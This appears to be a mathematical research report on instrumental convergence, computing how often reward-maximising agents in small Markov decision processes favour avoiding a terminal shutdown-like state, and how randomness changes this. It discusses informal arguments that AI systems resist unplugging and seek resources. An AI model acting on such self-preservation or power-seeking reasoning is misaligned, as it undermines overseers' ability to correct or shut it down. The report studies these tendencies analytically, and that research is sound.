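# Instrumental convergence of reward-maximising agents in deterministic and stochastic environments

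## The question and the model in which it is asked

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping options open, because these help with almost any final goal. Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence introduced it to explain why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might still behave badly. Later work studies a mathematical version in which an agent maximises reward in a small, fully specified world, where one can calculate whether the hypothesis holds.

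### The informal thesis

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so a plan that prevents the unplugging has higher expected utility than one that allows it. Acquiring computing power and money also raises expected utility, because more computing power would help the robot run its algorithms and money would pay for chess books and tutors. Very little of this depends on chess, since most other goals also go unfulfilled once the machine is off, and most also take resources.

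Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that attaining any of several instrumental values raises the chance of realising the agent's goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five such values: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a machine's intelligence is a poor guide to its final goal, and the shared intermediate goals are among the few things left to predict.

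The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the inference in Bostrom's sentence. A means can raise the chance that a goal comes about without agents who have that goal pursuing the means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He says that informal arguments like Bostrom's failed to persuade sceptics, so a growing number of theorists turned to theorems. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe a similar disagreement between researchers who expect intelligent agents to seek power and others who suspect that this expectation merely projects human instincts onto machines.

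### What a formal version has to fix

The phrase "a wide range of situations" is too vague for a proof. Being unplugged is very bad for the chess robot because it can't play chess afterwards. If the roboticist always plugged it back in a minute later, the argument would be much weaker. So a formal version must specify an environment, which is a complete account of which actions are possible and what can follow each one.

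It also needs a probability distribution over goals, so that "most goals" can be expressed as a number. Some goals favour being switched off, such as a reward function that gives reward only in the "off" state. Infinitely many reward functions favour shutdown and infinitely many favour staying on, so counting them cannot settle which group is larger.

Then there is time. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that reaches some way into the future, and an agent whose reward all but stops counting after the next step has much less use for survival. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, captures this. A reward loses weight by the factor γ with each step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight and at γ = 0.5 it keeps about a tenth of one per cent. A patient agent has γ near 1. (Economists often use the phrase the other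 way round, and so does Bostrom in a footnote, where a "very high discount rate" discourages investment. Here a high γ means patience.)

Thorstad reports that most of the theorems build on the model of Turner and colleagues. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) instead uses finite decision trees, with an arbitrary utility function over the final outcomes. The agent collects no rewards along the way, so there is nothing for γ to discount. Studying the effect of patience therefore requires the Markov setting.

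### States, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Turner and colleagues take both sets to be finite and leave the reward out of the definition, which separates the environment from the agent's goal.

A model with four states illustrates the vocabulary: Start, Off, A and B. (A and B come from part of the running example in the paper by Turner and colleagues.) At Start the agent can either *stop*, which leads to Off, or *go*, which leads to A. At A it can stay or cross to B. From B it can only return to A. Off is a terminal state, meaning that every action there leads back to it. Terminal states often stand for shutdown.

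This environment is deterministic because each action leads to exactly one next state. In a stochastic environment, at least one action can lead to any of several states, each with a fixed probability. The example would be stochastic if *go* led to A half the time and to Off the other half.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, for instance "*go* at Start, stay at A". Policies here neither randomise nor change over time. This restriction doesn't reduce the reward the agent can expect because, by a standard result, every finite MDP with γ strictly between 0 and 1 has a policy of this kind that does as well as any other.

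The value of a policy from a given state is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. Turner and colleagues compute this sum by way of the visit distribution, the discounted expected number of visits that a policy pays to each state. An agent that starts at Off visits Off at every step, and its discounted visits come to 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). An agent that starts at A and alternates between A and B pays 1/(1 − γ²) visits to A and γ/(1 − γ²) to B. Multiply the visits to each state by the reward of that state, add up, and the result is the value. In vector notation, with **f** for the visit distribution and **r** for the list of rewards,

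V = **f**(γ)ᵀ **r**.

The formula separates the role of the environment from that of the goal. The environment determines which vectors **f** are available from a state, and these vectors are the agent's options in an exact sense. The goal enters only through **r**, which determines the best option.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the rewards are 0.2 at Start, 0.5 at Off, 0.4 at A and 0.9 at B. There are three visit distributions from Start:

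| Policy | Visits to Start | Visits to Off | Visits to A | Visits to B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *stop* | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4.70 |
| *go*, then stay at A | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3.80 |
| *go*, then alternate | 1 | 0 | 4.74 | 4.26 | 5.93 |

An optimal policy has the highest achievable value from every state. With these rewards, the optimal policy is to go and then alternate. If *go* were the coin flip between A and Off described above, going and then staying at A would give 4.5 expected visits to each of them and a value of 4.25, halfway between the first two rows. This is because a random transition averages the visit distributions of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and so averages their values in the same way.

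Which plan is better also depends on γ. Off gives more reward than A at the first step, while the high reward at B comes a step later and then only every other step. The two plans tie at γ = 0.25, with stopping better below that value and going better above it. This is an optimal policy shift, the term Turner (2022) uses in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, for a change in the set of optimal policies as γ varies and the reward function stays fixed.

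### Goals drawn at random

One reward function shows only what one agent would do, so to find out what agents with unrelated goals would tend to do, we can draw the reward function at random. The standard choice is IID (independent and identically distributed) reward, meaning that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution X, for example the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The four rewards in the example could have been drawn this way.

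The appeal of IID reward is that it favours no state in advance. Exchange the labels of two states and the distribution over reward functions stays the same, so any lopsidedness in the agents' choices has to come from the way the environment connects its states. With other distributions one can get any answer one likes. Turner and colleagues make the point by putting all the probability on a reward function that pays only at the state to the agent's left: going left is then optimal with probability 1, and the mirror image of that distribution makes it optimal with probability 0. (Whether independent draws resemble the goals of any agent that people would build is a separate dispute.)

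The optimality probability of an action, at a given state and a given γ, is the probability over the draw of rewards that some optimal policy takes that action there. If a state has two actions, each leading to a different terminal state, the better action is the one whose terminal state drew the higher reward, and under IID reward each has an optimality probability of ½ at every γ. The probability is harder to find in richer environments, because solving an MDP for even one reward function takes some work and there are uncountably many reward functions. The visit distributions make the task manageable by reducing it to finding the probability that one fixed vector, multiplied by a random **r**, gives a higher value than each of a finite list of other vectors multiplied by the same **r**.

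X is assumed to be continuous unless stated otherwise, because a discrete X can produce ties. For example, if a separate coin toss sets the reward of each of the two terminal states to 0 or 1, the rewards are equal half the time. Both actions are then optimal, so each action has an optimality probability of ¾ and the two probabilities sum to 1.5. Under a continuous X, two different visit distributions have equal value with probability zero, so their optimality probabilities can be added without counting ties twice. Turner also proves that these probabilities change continuously with γ.

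Ties can also hide the effect of patience. In one of his examples, with three visit distributions, the shares are the same at every γ when the rewards are coin tosses and ties are split evenly, but they change with γ when the rewards are uniformly distributed. A comparison across discount rates could therefore miss the effect if it used coin-toss rewards.

### The two ends of the discount rate

The values γ = 0 and γ = 1 need separate treatment, since the definition of value breaks down at both.

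Rewards depend on states, and the agent collects the reward of its present state whatever it does next. If γ is exactly 0, only that reward counts, so every policy from Start in the example has a value of 0.2. Every policy is then optimal, and every action has an optimality probability of 1. For this reason, "γ = 0" here means the limit as γ falls towards 0. The present state's reward is the same under every policy, so when γ is positive but tiny, the comparison between policies depends almost entirely on the expected reward of the next state. The limiting agent is therefore greedy and takes the action with the highest expected reward one step ahead.

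If two actions tie at that step, the optimal action in the limit depends on the first later step at which their rewards differ, much as a dictionary orders words by their first differing letter. Turner illustrates this with two paths that both start with a reward of 1, after which one continues with 1 and the other with 0. An agent that looked only one step ahead could take either path, but only the one that continues with 1 is optimal in the limit. For almost all reward functions, the first step is enough to determine the optimal action.

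The discounted visits total 1/(1 − γ), which rises from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 100 at γ = 0.99 and is infinite at γ = 1. The remedy is again to take a limit, here of the set of optimal policies rather than of their values. This limit exists because there are finitely many policies and because, for a fixed reward function, any two visit distributions whose values are not equal at every γ can have equal value at no more than 2|S| − 1 values of γ between 0 and 1, where |S| is the number of states. Once γ is above the last of these values, the set of optimal policies no longer changes.

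However, there is no single γ below 1 above which the optimal choice stops changing for every reward function. For example, an agent may have to choose between a state that gives a reward of 0.995 at every step, starting immediately, and one that gives a reward of 1 at every step after an initial step with no reward. The first is better at γ = 0.99, and the second becomes better only when γ exceeds 0.995. If the lower reward is closer to 1, the switch happens at a higher γ.

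In the patient limit, as γ approaches 1, only the average reward per step over the long run matters, except when there are ties. A policy's visit distribution, multiplied by 1 − γ, converges in this limit to the share of time the policy spends in each state, called its recurrent state distribution (RSD). For the agent that alternates between A and B, the RSD is one half for each of those states and zero for Start, which the agent visits only once.

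### Domination and POWER

A visit distribution is dominated if no reward function makes it uniquely optimal at any γ strictly between 0 and 1. In the four-state example, alternating between A and B is not dominated, because if only B gives reward, the agent cannot stay there and alternating is the best it can do. If we add an action that lets the agent stay at B, alternating is still possible but becomes dominated. When A gives more reward than B, staying at A is better. When B gives more, moving to B and staying there is better. When they give the same reward, staying at either is at least as good as alternating.

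Actions can also be dominated. Suppose one action always leads to one state, another always leads to a second state, and a third leads to either state with equal probability. The third action's expected return is the average of the other two, so it cannot be higher than both. Turner shows that under a continuous distribution of rewards, a dominated visit distribution has an optimality probability of zero at every γ, including both limits.

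Optimality probability belongs to actions, while talk of power is usually about positions. For the latter Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V\* is the value of an optimal policy from state s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over the draw of rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward that the agent receives whatever it does, and the factor in front stops the number from growing without bound as γ nears 1. A terminal state under uniform IID reward has a POWER of ½, the average of a single draw.

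### The definition of convergence, and the question

In Turner's thesis, instrumental convergence exists starting at a state if two actions there have different optimality probabilities for some γ from 0 to 1. The state with two terminal neighbours does not meet this definition, because both of its actions have an optimality probability of ½ at every γ. A small difference at a single γ would be enough, such as one action being optimal for 51 draws in 100 and the other for 49.

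This is much weaker than what Bostrom had in mind, because a difference of any size counts and the favoured action need not have anything to do with survival or resources. The model also assumes that an agent will do what would help it achieve its goals, a step that the informal argument had to establish and that Thorstad questions. In the model, the assumption holds because the reward function contains everything the agent values, including any scruples about robbing banks, and an optimal agent by definition does whatever best serves those values. The step needs an argument again when someone applies the results to an agent that is not optimal, or whose values no reward function of this form describes.

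The question is how chance in the environment affects instrumental convergence. Several of the thesis's propositions about convergence are stated only for deterministic environments, but it is not obvious that chance should make a difference. A coin toss between two states just gives another vector of expected visits, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to stochastic environments, although their paper illustrates them with a deterministic one.

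The comparison has two parts. The first is whether tendencies exist in both deterministic and stochastic environments, and at which discount rates. Under the definition above, a tendency exists whenever the two actions have different optimality probabilities, regardless of which is higher. The second part is therefore whether tendencies favour the same actions in both kinds of environment, when both have them. For example, an agent that tends to avoid the terminal state when every move has a certain outcome might not tend to avoid it when some outcomes are random.

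## One small environment worked out, with and without chance

An agent at Start has two actions. *Stop* leads to a terminal state O. *Continue* leads to a state H, where the agent chooses between two more terminal states, A and B. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This environment is small enough to solve exactly by hand, yet the agent's patience still affects the result.

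### Every move certain

The agent collects the reward of Start whatever it does, so that reward drops out of the comparison. If the agent stops, it receives r(O) at every later step, which is worth γ r(O)/(1 − γ). If it continues, it receives r(H) once and then, for ever after, the larger of r(A) and r(B). Write M for that larger reward. Continuing is then worth γ r(H) + γ² M/(1 − γ). Dividing both amounts by γ/(1 − γ) shows that *Continue* is optimal when

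(1 − γ) r(H) + γ M > r(O).

The left side, W, is a weighted average of two rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1. The weight moves from H to the final state as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose a goal gives rewards of 0.65 at O, 0.3 at H, 0.8 at A and 0.1 at B. Then W = 0.3 + 0.5γ, which exceeds 0.65 when γ is above 0.7. An agent with this goal therefore stops if γ is below 0.7 and continues if γ is above it.

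To find the share of all goals that favour *Continue*, we can use a convenient property of the uniform distribution: the probability that r(O) falls below a fixed number w between 0 and 1 is w itself. W is random, but it is independent of r(O), so the probability that r(O) falls below W is simply the average of W. The average of r(H) is 1/2. The average of M is 2/3, because n uniform draws divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, which puts the highest draw at n/(n + 1) on average. The optimality probability of *Continue* is therefore

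(1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

The probability that *Continue* is optimal is 0.583 at γ = 0.5 and 0.65 at γ = 0.9. It approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1, because O, A and B are then equally likely to be the best final state and *Continue* leads to two of them. At γ = 0 it is 1/2, since a greedy agent compares only O with H and their rewards come from the same distribution.

Greater patience moves some goals from *Continue* to *Stop* and others from *Stop* to *Continue*. If H has the highest of the four rewards and O the second highest, a greedy agent continues in order to collect the reward at H, but a very patient one stops, because O has a higher reward than both A and B. Two of the 24 equally likely orderings of the rewards fit this description, so 1/12 of goals move from *Continue* to *Stop* as γ goes from 0 to 1. Another 1/4 move the other way, because O's reward is higher than H's but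 lower than at least one of A's and B's. The difference between 1/4 and 1/12 is the 1/6 in the formula. No goal switches more than once, because W changes linearly with γ.

The tendency comes from the choice at H. If H led only to A, the average of W would be 1/2 at every γ, and the extra step would not change the probability. If H offered n terminal states, the probability would be 1/2 + γ(n − 1)/(2(n + 1)). With ten terminal states, a very patient agent (γ close to 1) would continue for about ten goals in eleven.

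*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), the first version of the paper by Turner and colleagues, gives formulas for an environment of the same shape. The single branch, which corresponds to *Stop*, has a probability of (3 − γ)/6, and each of the other two plans has a probability of (3 + γ)/12. These formulas agree with the result above because the probabilities of the other two plans add up to (3 + γ)/6 = 1/2 + γ/6.

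Turner also gives the figures for rewards that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The single branch then has probability 10/24 and each of the other plans 7/24. One can check this by going through the 16 equally likely assignments of 0 and 1 to O, H, A and B. *Stop* is the only optimal plan in five of them, ties with one other plan in two, and ties with both in another two. Splitting the ties evenly gives *Stop* 5 + 1 + 2/3 of the 16 assignments, which is 10/24.

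None of these wins depends on the exact value of γ between 0 and 1, so coin-toss rewards don't show the effect of patience here. If the reward at O is 1, no plan can beat stopping, and if it is 0, any plan that collects at least one reward of 1 beats stopping. The coin-toss figures match the uniform ones only at γ = 1/2.

### An unreliable choice at H

Turner's 2019 paper covers only deterministic environments. The four stochastic variants below, their arithmetic, and the later calculations with other reward distributions are original to this report.

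First, suppose that the agent's choice at H misfires with probability ε. An agent that aims for A ends up in B with probability ε, and an agent that aims for B ends up in A equally often. As long as ε is no more than 1/2, the agent does best to aim for whichever state has the higher reward. It gets that reward with probability 1 − ε and the lower one with probability ε. The lower of two uniform draws averages 1/3, so the average of W becomes

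(1 − γ)/2 + γ[(1 − ε) × 2/3 + ε × 1/3] = 1/2 + γ(1 − 2ε)/6.

The factor 1 − 2ε appears because a misfire rate of ε is equivalent to deciding the final state by a fair coin flip with probability 2ε, since the flip gives the wrong state half the time. In all other cases, the agent reaches the state it chose. When the flip decides, having two possible final states is worth no more on average than having one.

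At ε = 1/2 the coin always chooses and the tendency disappears at every γ. A and B are both still reachable, so counting the states that lie behind an action can't be the right way to predict how often it is optimal. The agent has to be able to choose between them. (If ε is above 1/2, the agent can aim for the state it doesn't want, and the tendency comes back.)

The goal from the earlier example shows how chance can change an individual agent's optimal action. At γ = 0.9, continuing had a per-step value of W = 0.75, compared with 0.65 for stopping. If ε = 0.2, the final state is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66 on average, so W falls to 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.624 and stopping becomes optimal.

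### An accident on the way

Now suppose the choice at H always works, but *Continue* reaches H only with probability 1 − p. When it fails, the effect depends on where the agent lands.

If the agent lands in O, the same state that *Stop* leads to, then continuing is worth p r(O) + (1 − p)W. This exceeds r(O) exactly when

(1 − p)(W − r(O)) > 0,

and for any p below 1 that is the same condition as W > r(O). Each goal favours the same action as before, so the probability stays at 1/2 + γ/6. If O represents shutdown, a 99% chance that shutdown will happen anyway doesn't make stopping optimal for any additional goal. The agent gains less by continuing, since the advantage shrinks by the factor 1 − p (and the POWER of Start falls with it), but optimality probability records only which action is better and ignores the margin. At p = 1 there is a jump. The two actions then do the same thing, so they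 always tie, and each has an optimality probability of 1.

If the agent instead lands in a separate terminal state D, with its own reward, continuing is worth p r(D) + (1 − p)W. This quantity is again independent of r(O), so its average gives the probability:

p/2 + (1 − p)(1/2 + γ/6) = 1/2 + (1 − p)γ/6.

This time chance changes which action some goals favour, and it does so in both directions. At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the goal from the earlier example still favours *Continue* if the reward at D is 0.9, because continuing is worth 0.18 + 0.6 = 0.78 and stopping is worth 0.65. If the reward at D is 0.2, continuing is worth only 0.64, so the goal favours stopping. Other goals favour *Continue* only because of the accident, when the reward at D is very high. On balance the tendency to favour *Continue* weakens, because when the accident happens the agent gets a single randomly drawn reward instead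 of the better of two.

The table gives the optimality probability of *Continue* when the misfire or accident has a probability of 0.2.

| Environment | γ → 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move certain | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.650 |
| Choice at H misfires (ε = 0.2) | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.590 |
| *Continue* may land in O (p = 0.2) | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.650 |
| *Continue* may land in D (p = 0.2) | 0.500 | 0.567 | 0.620 |

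The misfire at H and the accident that leads to D happen equally often, but the misfire removes two fifths of the tendency and the accident removes one fifth. The misfire has the larger effect because it leaves the agent stuck with the worse of two states, which averages 1/3, while D averages 1/2.

Every figure in the table is at least one half, as it must be when rewards are uniform, *Stop* leads to O for certain, and the agent can't reach O after continuing. Under these conditions, the optimality probability of *Continue* is the average, over goals, of the reward per step from the best plan after continuing, however much chance is involved in what follows. Any plan fixed in advance averages 1/2, and the best plan for each goal does at least as well. Chance after *Continue* can therefore erase the tendency to continue under these conditions, but can't reverse it.

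### A coin toss behind *Stop*

Now suppose *Stop* is the random action and leads to terminal state O₁ or O₂ with equal probability, while *Continue* and the choice at H are deterministic. Stopping is then worth Y per step, where Y is the average of r(O₁) and r(O₂).

In the patient limit only the final states count, and stopping is optimal when A and B both have lower rewards than Y. For a given value of Y, each of them does so with probability Y, and both do with probability Y². The optimality probability of *Continue* is therefore 1 minus the average of Y². The average of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. A single uniform draw has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so in the original environment the calculation gives

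1 − (1/4 + 1/12) = 2/3,

as before. The average of two independent draws has the same mean but half the variance, and the result becomes

1 − (1/4 + 1/24) = 17/24,

or about 0.708. Turner points out the same effect of averaging, a lower variance with an unchanged mean, in another example.

Lower variance makes a patient agent less likely to choose *Stop*, because stopping must yield more than the better of A and B, which most often takes an unusually high reward. Suppose the better of A and B has reward 0.8. The agent would stop for a certain 0.9 at O₁, but not for a toss between 0.9 and 0.3, which averages 0.6. The toss can also raise a low reward to a middling one, but that would usually still be less than the better of A and B. If *Stop* led to a lottery over more and more equally likely terminal states, Y would approach 1/2 and the probability of *Continue* would approach 3/4.

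If the agent could choose between O₁ and O₂ itself, giving *Stop* a second terminal state would have had the opposite effect. Each side would then have two final states, and a very patient agent would be as likely to stop as to continue.

The coin toss also strengthens the tendency at lower values of γ. The probability of *Continue* is 37/60, or about 0.617, at γ = 0.5 and about 0.698 at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.583 and 0.650 when every move is certain. In these examples, chance can weaken the tendency, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on where the randomness occurs.

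### Rewards that are not uniform

Of the four changes, only the accident that lands in O has the same effect for every reward distribution. It leaves the condition for continuing unchanged for each goal, so how often each goal comes up doesn't matter.

The effect of the coin toss behind *Stop* is less robust. In the deterministic environment, a very patient agent continues with probability 2/3 under any continuous X, because the three final states are interchangeable. With the toss, the probability depends on the shape of X. A distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 can be described by its cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability that a draw is at most x. The uniform distribution has F(x) = x. If F(x) is the square root of x, low rewards are more common, and the toss leaves the probability at 2/3. If F(x) is the fourth root of x, most rewards are close to zero, and the toss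 lowers the probability to about 0.615. In that case A and B are probably both close to worthless, so a toss with even one good state among its outcomes often beats them.

The floor of one half can fail too. Turner gives an example of two actions that are equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards but not under F(x) = x², which makes high rewards more common. The same distribution can reverse the tendency in the Stop/Continue environment. Suppose again that *Stop* always leads to O and that a fair coin decides between A and B. In the patient limit, *Continue* is optimal when r(O) is lower than the average of r(A) and r(B). The probability of this is the expected square of that average. A single draw has mean 2/3 and variance 1/18, so the average of two draws has variance 1/36, and the probability is 4/9 + 1/36 = 17/36, or about 0.47. A single draw exceeds its mean 5 times in 9, while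 the average of two draws stays closer to the mean. Very patient agents would continue for two goals in three if they controlled the choice at H, but they are slightly more likely to stop when a coin controls it.

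## Proofs and counterexamples for stochastic environments

In a deterministic environment with IID reward, a greedy agent (γ close to 0) has no tendencies, because each action leads to a single state and any two states are equally likely to have the higher reward. A tendency can only appear when the agent looks further ahead. Turner's thesis gives a small example where one random action is enough to create a tendency in a greedy agent.

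### A tendency without patience

The agent has three actions: a₁ leads to state s₁, a₂ leads to s₂ or s₃ with equal probability, and a₃ leads to s₃. Rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and γ approaches 0, so the agent compares r₁, r₃ and the average of r₂ and r₃.

Turner states that a₁ is more likely to be optimal than either of the others, but he doesn't give the probabilities. (The probabilities derived here, and all later ones in this section that are not credited to Turner or another author, are original to this report.)

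The average of r₂ and r₃ is below r₃ exactly when r₃ > r₂, so a₃ beats the toss in exactly that case. Therefore a₃ is optimal when s₃ has the highest of the three rewards, which happens with probability 1/3.

The toss is optimal when r₂ > r₃ and the average of the two is above r₁. The first condition holds with probability 1/2. The average is independent of which reward is larger, so its mean is still 1/2 when r₂ > r₃, and a uniform r₁ falls below it with probability 1/2. The toss is therefore optimal with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which leaves 5/12 for a₁.

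If a₂ led to s₂ for certain, each action would be optimal with probability 1/3. The toss changes the optimal action from a₂ to a₁ for one twelfth of all goals. For example, suppose the rewards are 0.7 at s₁, 0.8 at s₂ and 0.2 at s₃. The agent would choose a₂ if it led to s₂ for certain, but the toss has an expected reward of only 0.5, so the agent chooses a₁ and goes to s₁.

The ranking of the three actions doesn't depend on rewards being uniformly distributed. Under any continuous X, a₃ is optimal with probability 1/3. The toss can be optimal only when s₂ has the highest of the three rewards, and even then a₁ is sometimes better. The toss is therefore optimal with probability below 1/3, and a₁ with probability above 1/3.

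If all three states are terminal, each action's expected reward is the same at every later step, so γ doesn't affect which action is optimal. The probabilities are then 5/12, 1/4 and 1/3 at every γ, and no goal has an optimal policy shift. Turner proves that in a deterministic environment without dominated plans, a tendency at some γ implies that some plan's optimality probability changes with γ. He also conjectures that deterministic environments in which no policy shifts are possible have no instrumental convergence (Conjecture F.172). This example shows that neither statement extends to stochastic environments.

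### Why a toss is less often the best option

The toss in Turner's example shares a state with a₃, which makes the cause harder to see. Suppose instead that two actions lead with certainty to s₁ and s₂ respectively, and a third leads to one of two other states by a fair coin toss. A very patient agent faced the same comparison between A, B and the coin toss behind *Stop*, and the earlier calculation also applies to an agent with no patience. The toss is optimal with probability 7/24 (about 0.292), and each certain action with probability 17/48 (about 0.354).

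The cause is also the same: averaging makes extreme values rarer, and the best of several options usually has an unusually high value. (The toss is also less often the worst option. It is worst with probability 7/24 and in the middle with probability 10/24.)

The effect depends on the number of alternatives. Under uniform reward, the toss is optimal for half of goals when the only alternative is a single certain outcome. When there are nine certain outcomes, the toss is optimal for about 3.6% of goals, whereas a tenth certain outcome would be optimal for 10%.

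In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow found the same mechanism in one-off decisions, without using MDPs. He represents an agent's desires as numbers assigned to the possible outcomes, drawn independently from distributions that are symmetric around a common mean. Given two options, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either, however much chance each involves. Given three or more, it can be more likely to prefer the one that leaves less to chance.

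Gallow considers the case where the utilities of all outcomes are drawn from the same normal distribution and no two options share a possible outcome. He proves that an option is more likely to be the best available if its expected utility has a larger standard deviation across random desires. This standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the sum of the option's squared outcome probabilities, which is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss. In his illustration, three options with different standard deviations have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being best, from the largest standard deviation to the smallest. In the example with two certain outcomes and a coin toss, the toss is optimal with a probability of about 0.304 if rewards are normally rather than uniformly distributed.

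An option can lose only so much in this way. Gallow shows that, when desires are symmetric and options share no outcomes, each of n options is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1/4 for three options. Under uniform reward, a lottery over k equally likely states is better than two certain outcomes with probability 1/4 + 1/(12k), which approaches Gallow's bound as k grows.

This tendency has no particular connection with staying in operation. Suppose one action leads for certain to shutdown, and each of two others leads with equal probability to one of two states that no other action can reach. A greedy agent with uniform random rewards then chooses shutdown for about 38% of goals (23/60) and each of the other actions for about 31%. Gallow similarly suggests that cognitive enhancement, which is on Bostrom's list, may leave more to chance because the agent can't be sure what it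 will choose afterwards, and that for a highly disruptive agent even survival may leave more to chance than death.

### Matching lotteries and dominated lotteries

Randomness doesn't always create a tendency in greedy agents. Suppose each of three actions has its own target state, which it reaches 70% of the time, slipping to each of the other two targets 15% of the time. The expected reward of an action is then 0.55 times the reward of its target plus 0.15 times the sum of all three rewards. The sum is the same for every action, so the agent aims for the target with the highest reward, as it would without slips, and chooses each action with probability 1/3.

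Turner proves a general result of this kind in Proposition F.135. Suppose that some relabelling of the states turns one action's lottery at a state into another's, and maps the set of non-dominated lotteries at that state onto itself. Under IID reward, the two actions then have equal optimality probabilities in the limit as γ approaches 0. The proof relabels the rewards in the same way, which leaves their distribution unchanged and turns every goal that favours one action into a goal that favours the other.

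The condition on the whole set of lotteries matters. In Turner's three-action example, a₁ and a₃ both have certain outcomes, and swapping the labels of s₁ and s₃ turns one into the other. But the swap also turns the toss between s₂ and s₃ into a toss between s₂ and s₁, which isn't available. So the proposition doesn't apply, and a₁ and a₃ have different probabilities of being optimal, 5/12 and 1/3. However, the condition isn't necessary for equality. A certain outcome and a toss between two other states are equally likely to be optimal under uniform reward, although no relabelling turns one into the other.

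A stochastic action is least likely to be optimal when other actions lead with certainty to each of its possible outcomes. In Turner's Figure F.16, one action leads to s₂, another leads to s₃, and a third leads randomly to one or the other. The third action is dominated whatever its odds, so its optimality probability is zero at every γ. If s₂ and s₃ are terminal, the two deterministic actions each have an optimality probability of 1/2, so adding the stochastic action creates instrumental convergence under Turner's definition.

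An action is dominated if no goal makes it a greedy agent's only best action. In a deterministic environment, an action that leads to a state no other action reaches is never dominated, because it is the only best action when the goal rewards just that state. In a stochastic environment, an action with a random outcome can be dominated by actions whose outcomes are also random. For example, if three actions lead to s₂ with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and otherwise to s₃, the middle one is dominated because its expected reward is always the average of the other two.

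Gallow discusses a decision of the same form, in which the agent can bring about any outcome for certain or choose an act that might bring about any of them. The uncertain act is never better than all the others, whatever the agent desires. But he thinks the model's outcomes leave too much out. Real agents can care about how an outcome came about, and an agent that prefers not to know the future may prefer the uncertain act. In an MDP, we could represent this by giving the lottery its own copies of s₂ and s₃, each with an independent reward. With terminal states, uniform rewards and a fair toss, the probability that the lottery is optimal would then rise from zero to 7/24. The agent therefore avoids this lottery completely or only somewhat, depending on how finely the model distinguishes states.

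### The reward distribution matters at once

In a deterministic environment, the shape of the reward distribution X does not affect how likely each action is to be optimal for a greedy agent (γ = 0). Turner gives a deterministic example in which two actions are equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards. Under F(x) = x², one of them is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, which equals 1/2 at γ = 0 but not when 0 < γ < 1.

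When an action is random, the shape of X can affect the probability that the action is optimal, even at γ = 0. Suppose an agent chooses between one certain outcome and a fair coin toss between two other states, which is the choice the very patient agent faced when a coin decided between A and B. As before, the toss is optimal with probability 1/2 under uniform reward and 17/36, or about 0.47, if F(x) = x². The probability is about 0.54 if F(x) = √x.

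Which action the tendency favours can therefore depend on the reward distribution X. The cumulative distribution function √x, unlike x², favours the toss because it makes low rewards common, so a single draw is usually below the mean. Gallow's result about pairs of options explains why the uniform distribution, which is symmetric, lies between these cases.

### Restarts are a form of impatience

Some kinds of randomness affect an agent's choices only by making it less patient. Suppose that at every step, whatever the state and action, there is a probability ε of a restart, which is a jump to a state drawn from one fixed distribution. Otherwise the agent moves as usual. Restarts also happen from terminal states, so an agent that has shut down will eventually move to another state.

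Write V(s) for the optimal value of state s in this new environment, and v for the average of V over the restart distribution. Let E[V | s, a] be the expected value of the next state when the agent takes action a in s and no restart happens. Then

V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ {(1 − ε) E[V | s, a] + εv}.

The number v is the same for every action and every state, so we can take it out of the maximum:

V(s) = [R(s) + γεv] + γ(1 − ε) maxₐ E[V | s, a].

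This is the equation for the original environment with a discount rate of γ(1 − ε) and γεv added to every reward. Adding the same amount to every reward raises the value of every policy equally, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. The optimal policies with restarts are therefore those of the original environment at the discount rate γ(1 − ε).

*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) proves this for restarts that are equally likely to lead to any state. The proof works for any fixed restart distribution, since it uses only the fact that v is constant. The paper studies agents that plan from limited data and can easily put too much trust in an inaccurate model of the environment. Lowering the discount rate and mixing random jumps into the model are both remedies for this, and the theorem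 shows that they can produce the same plan.

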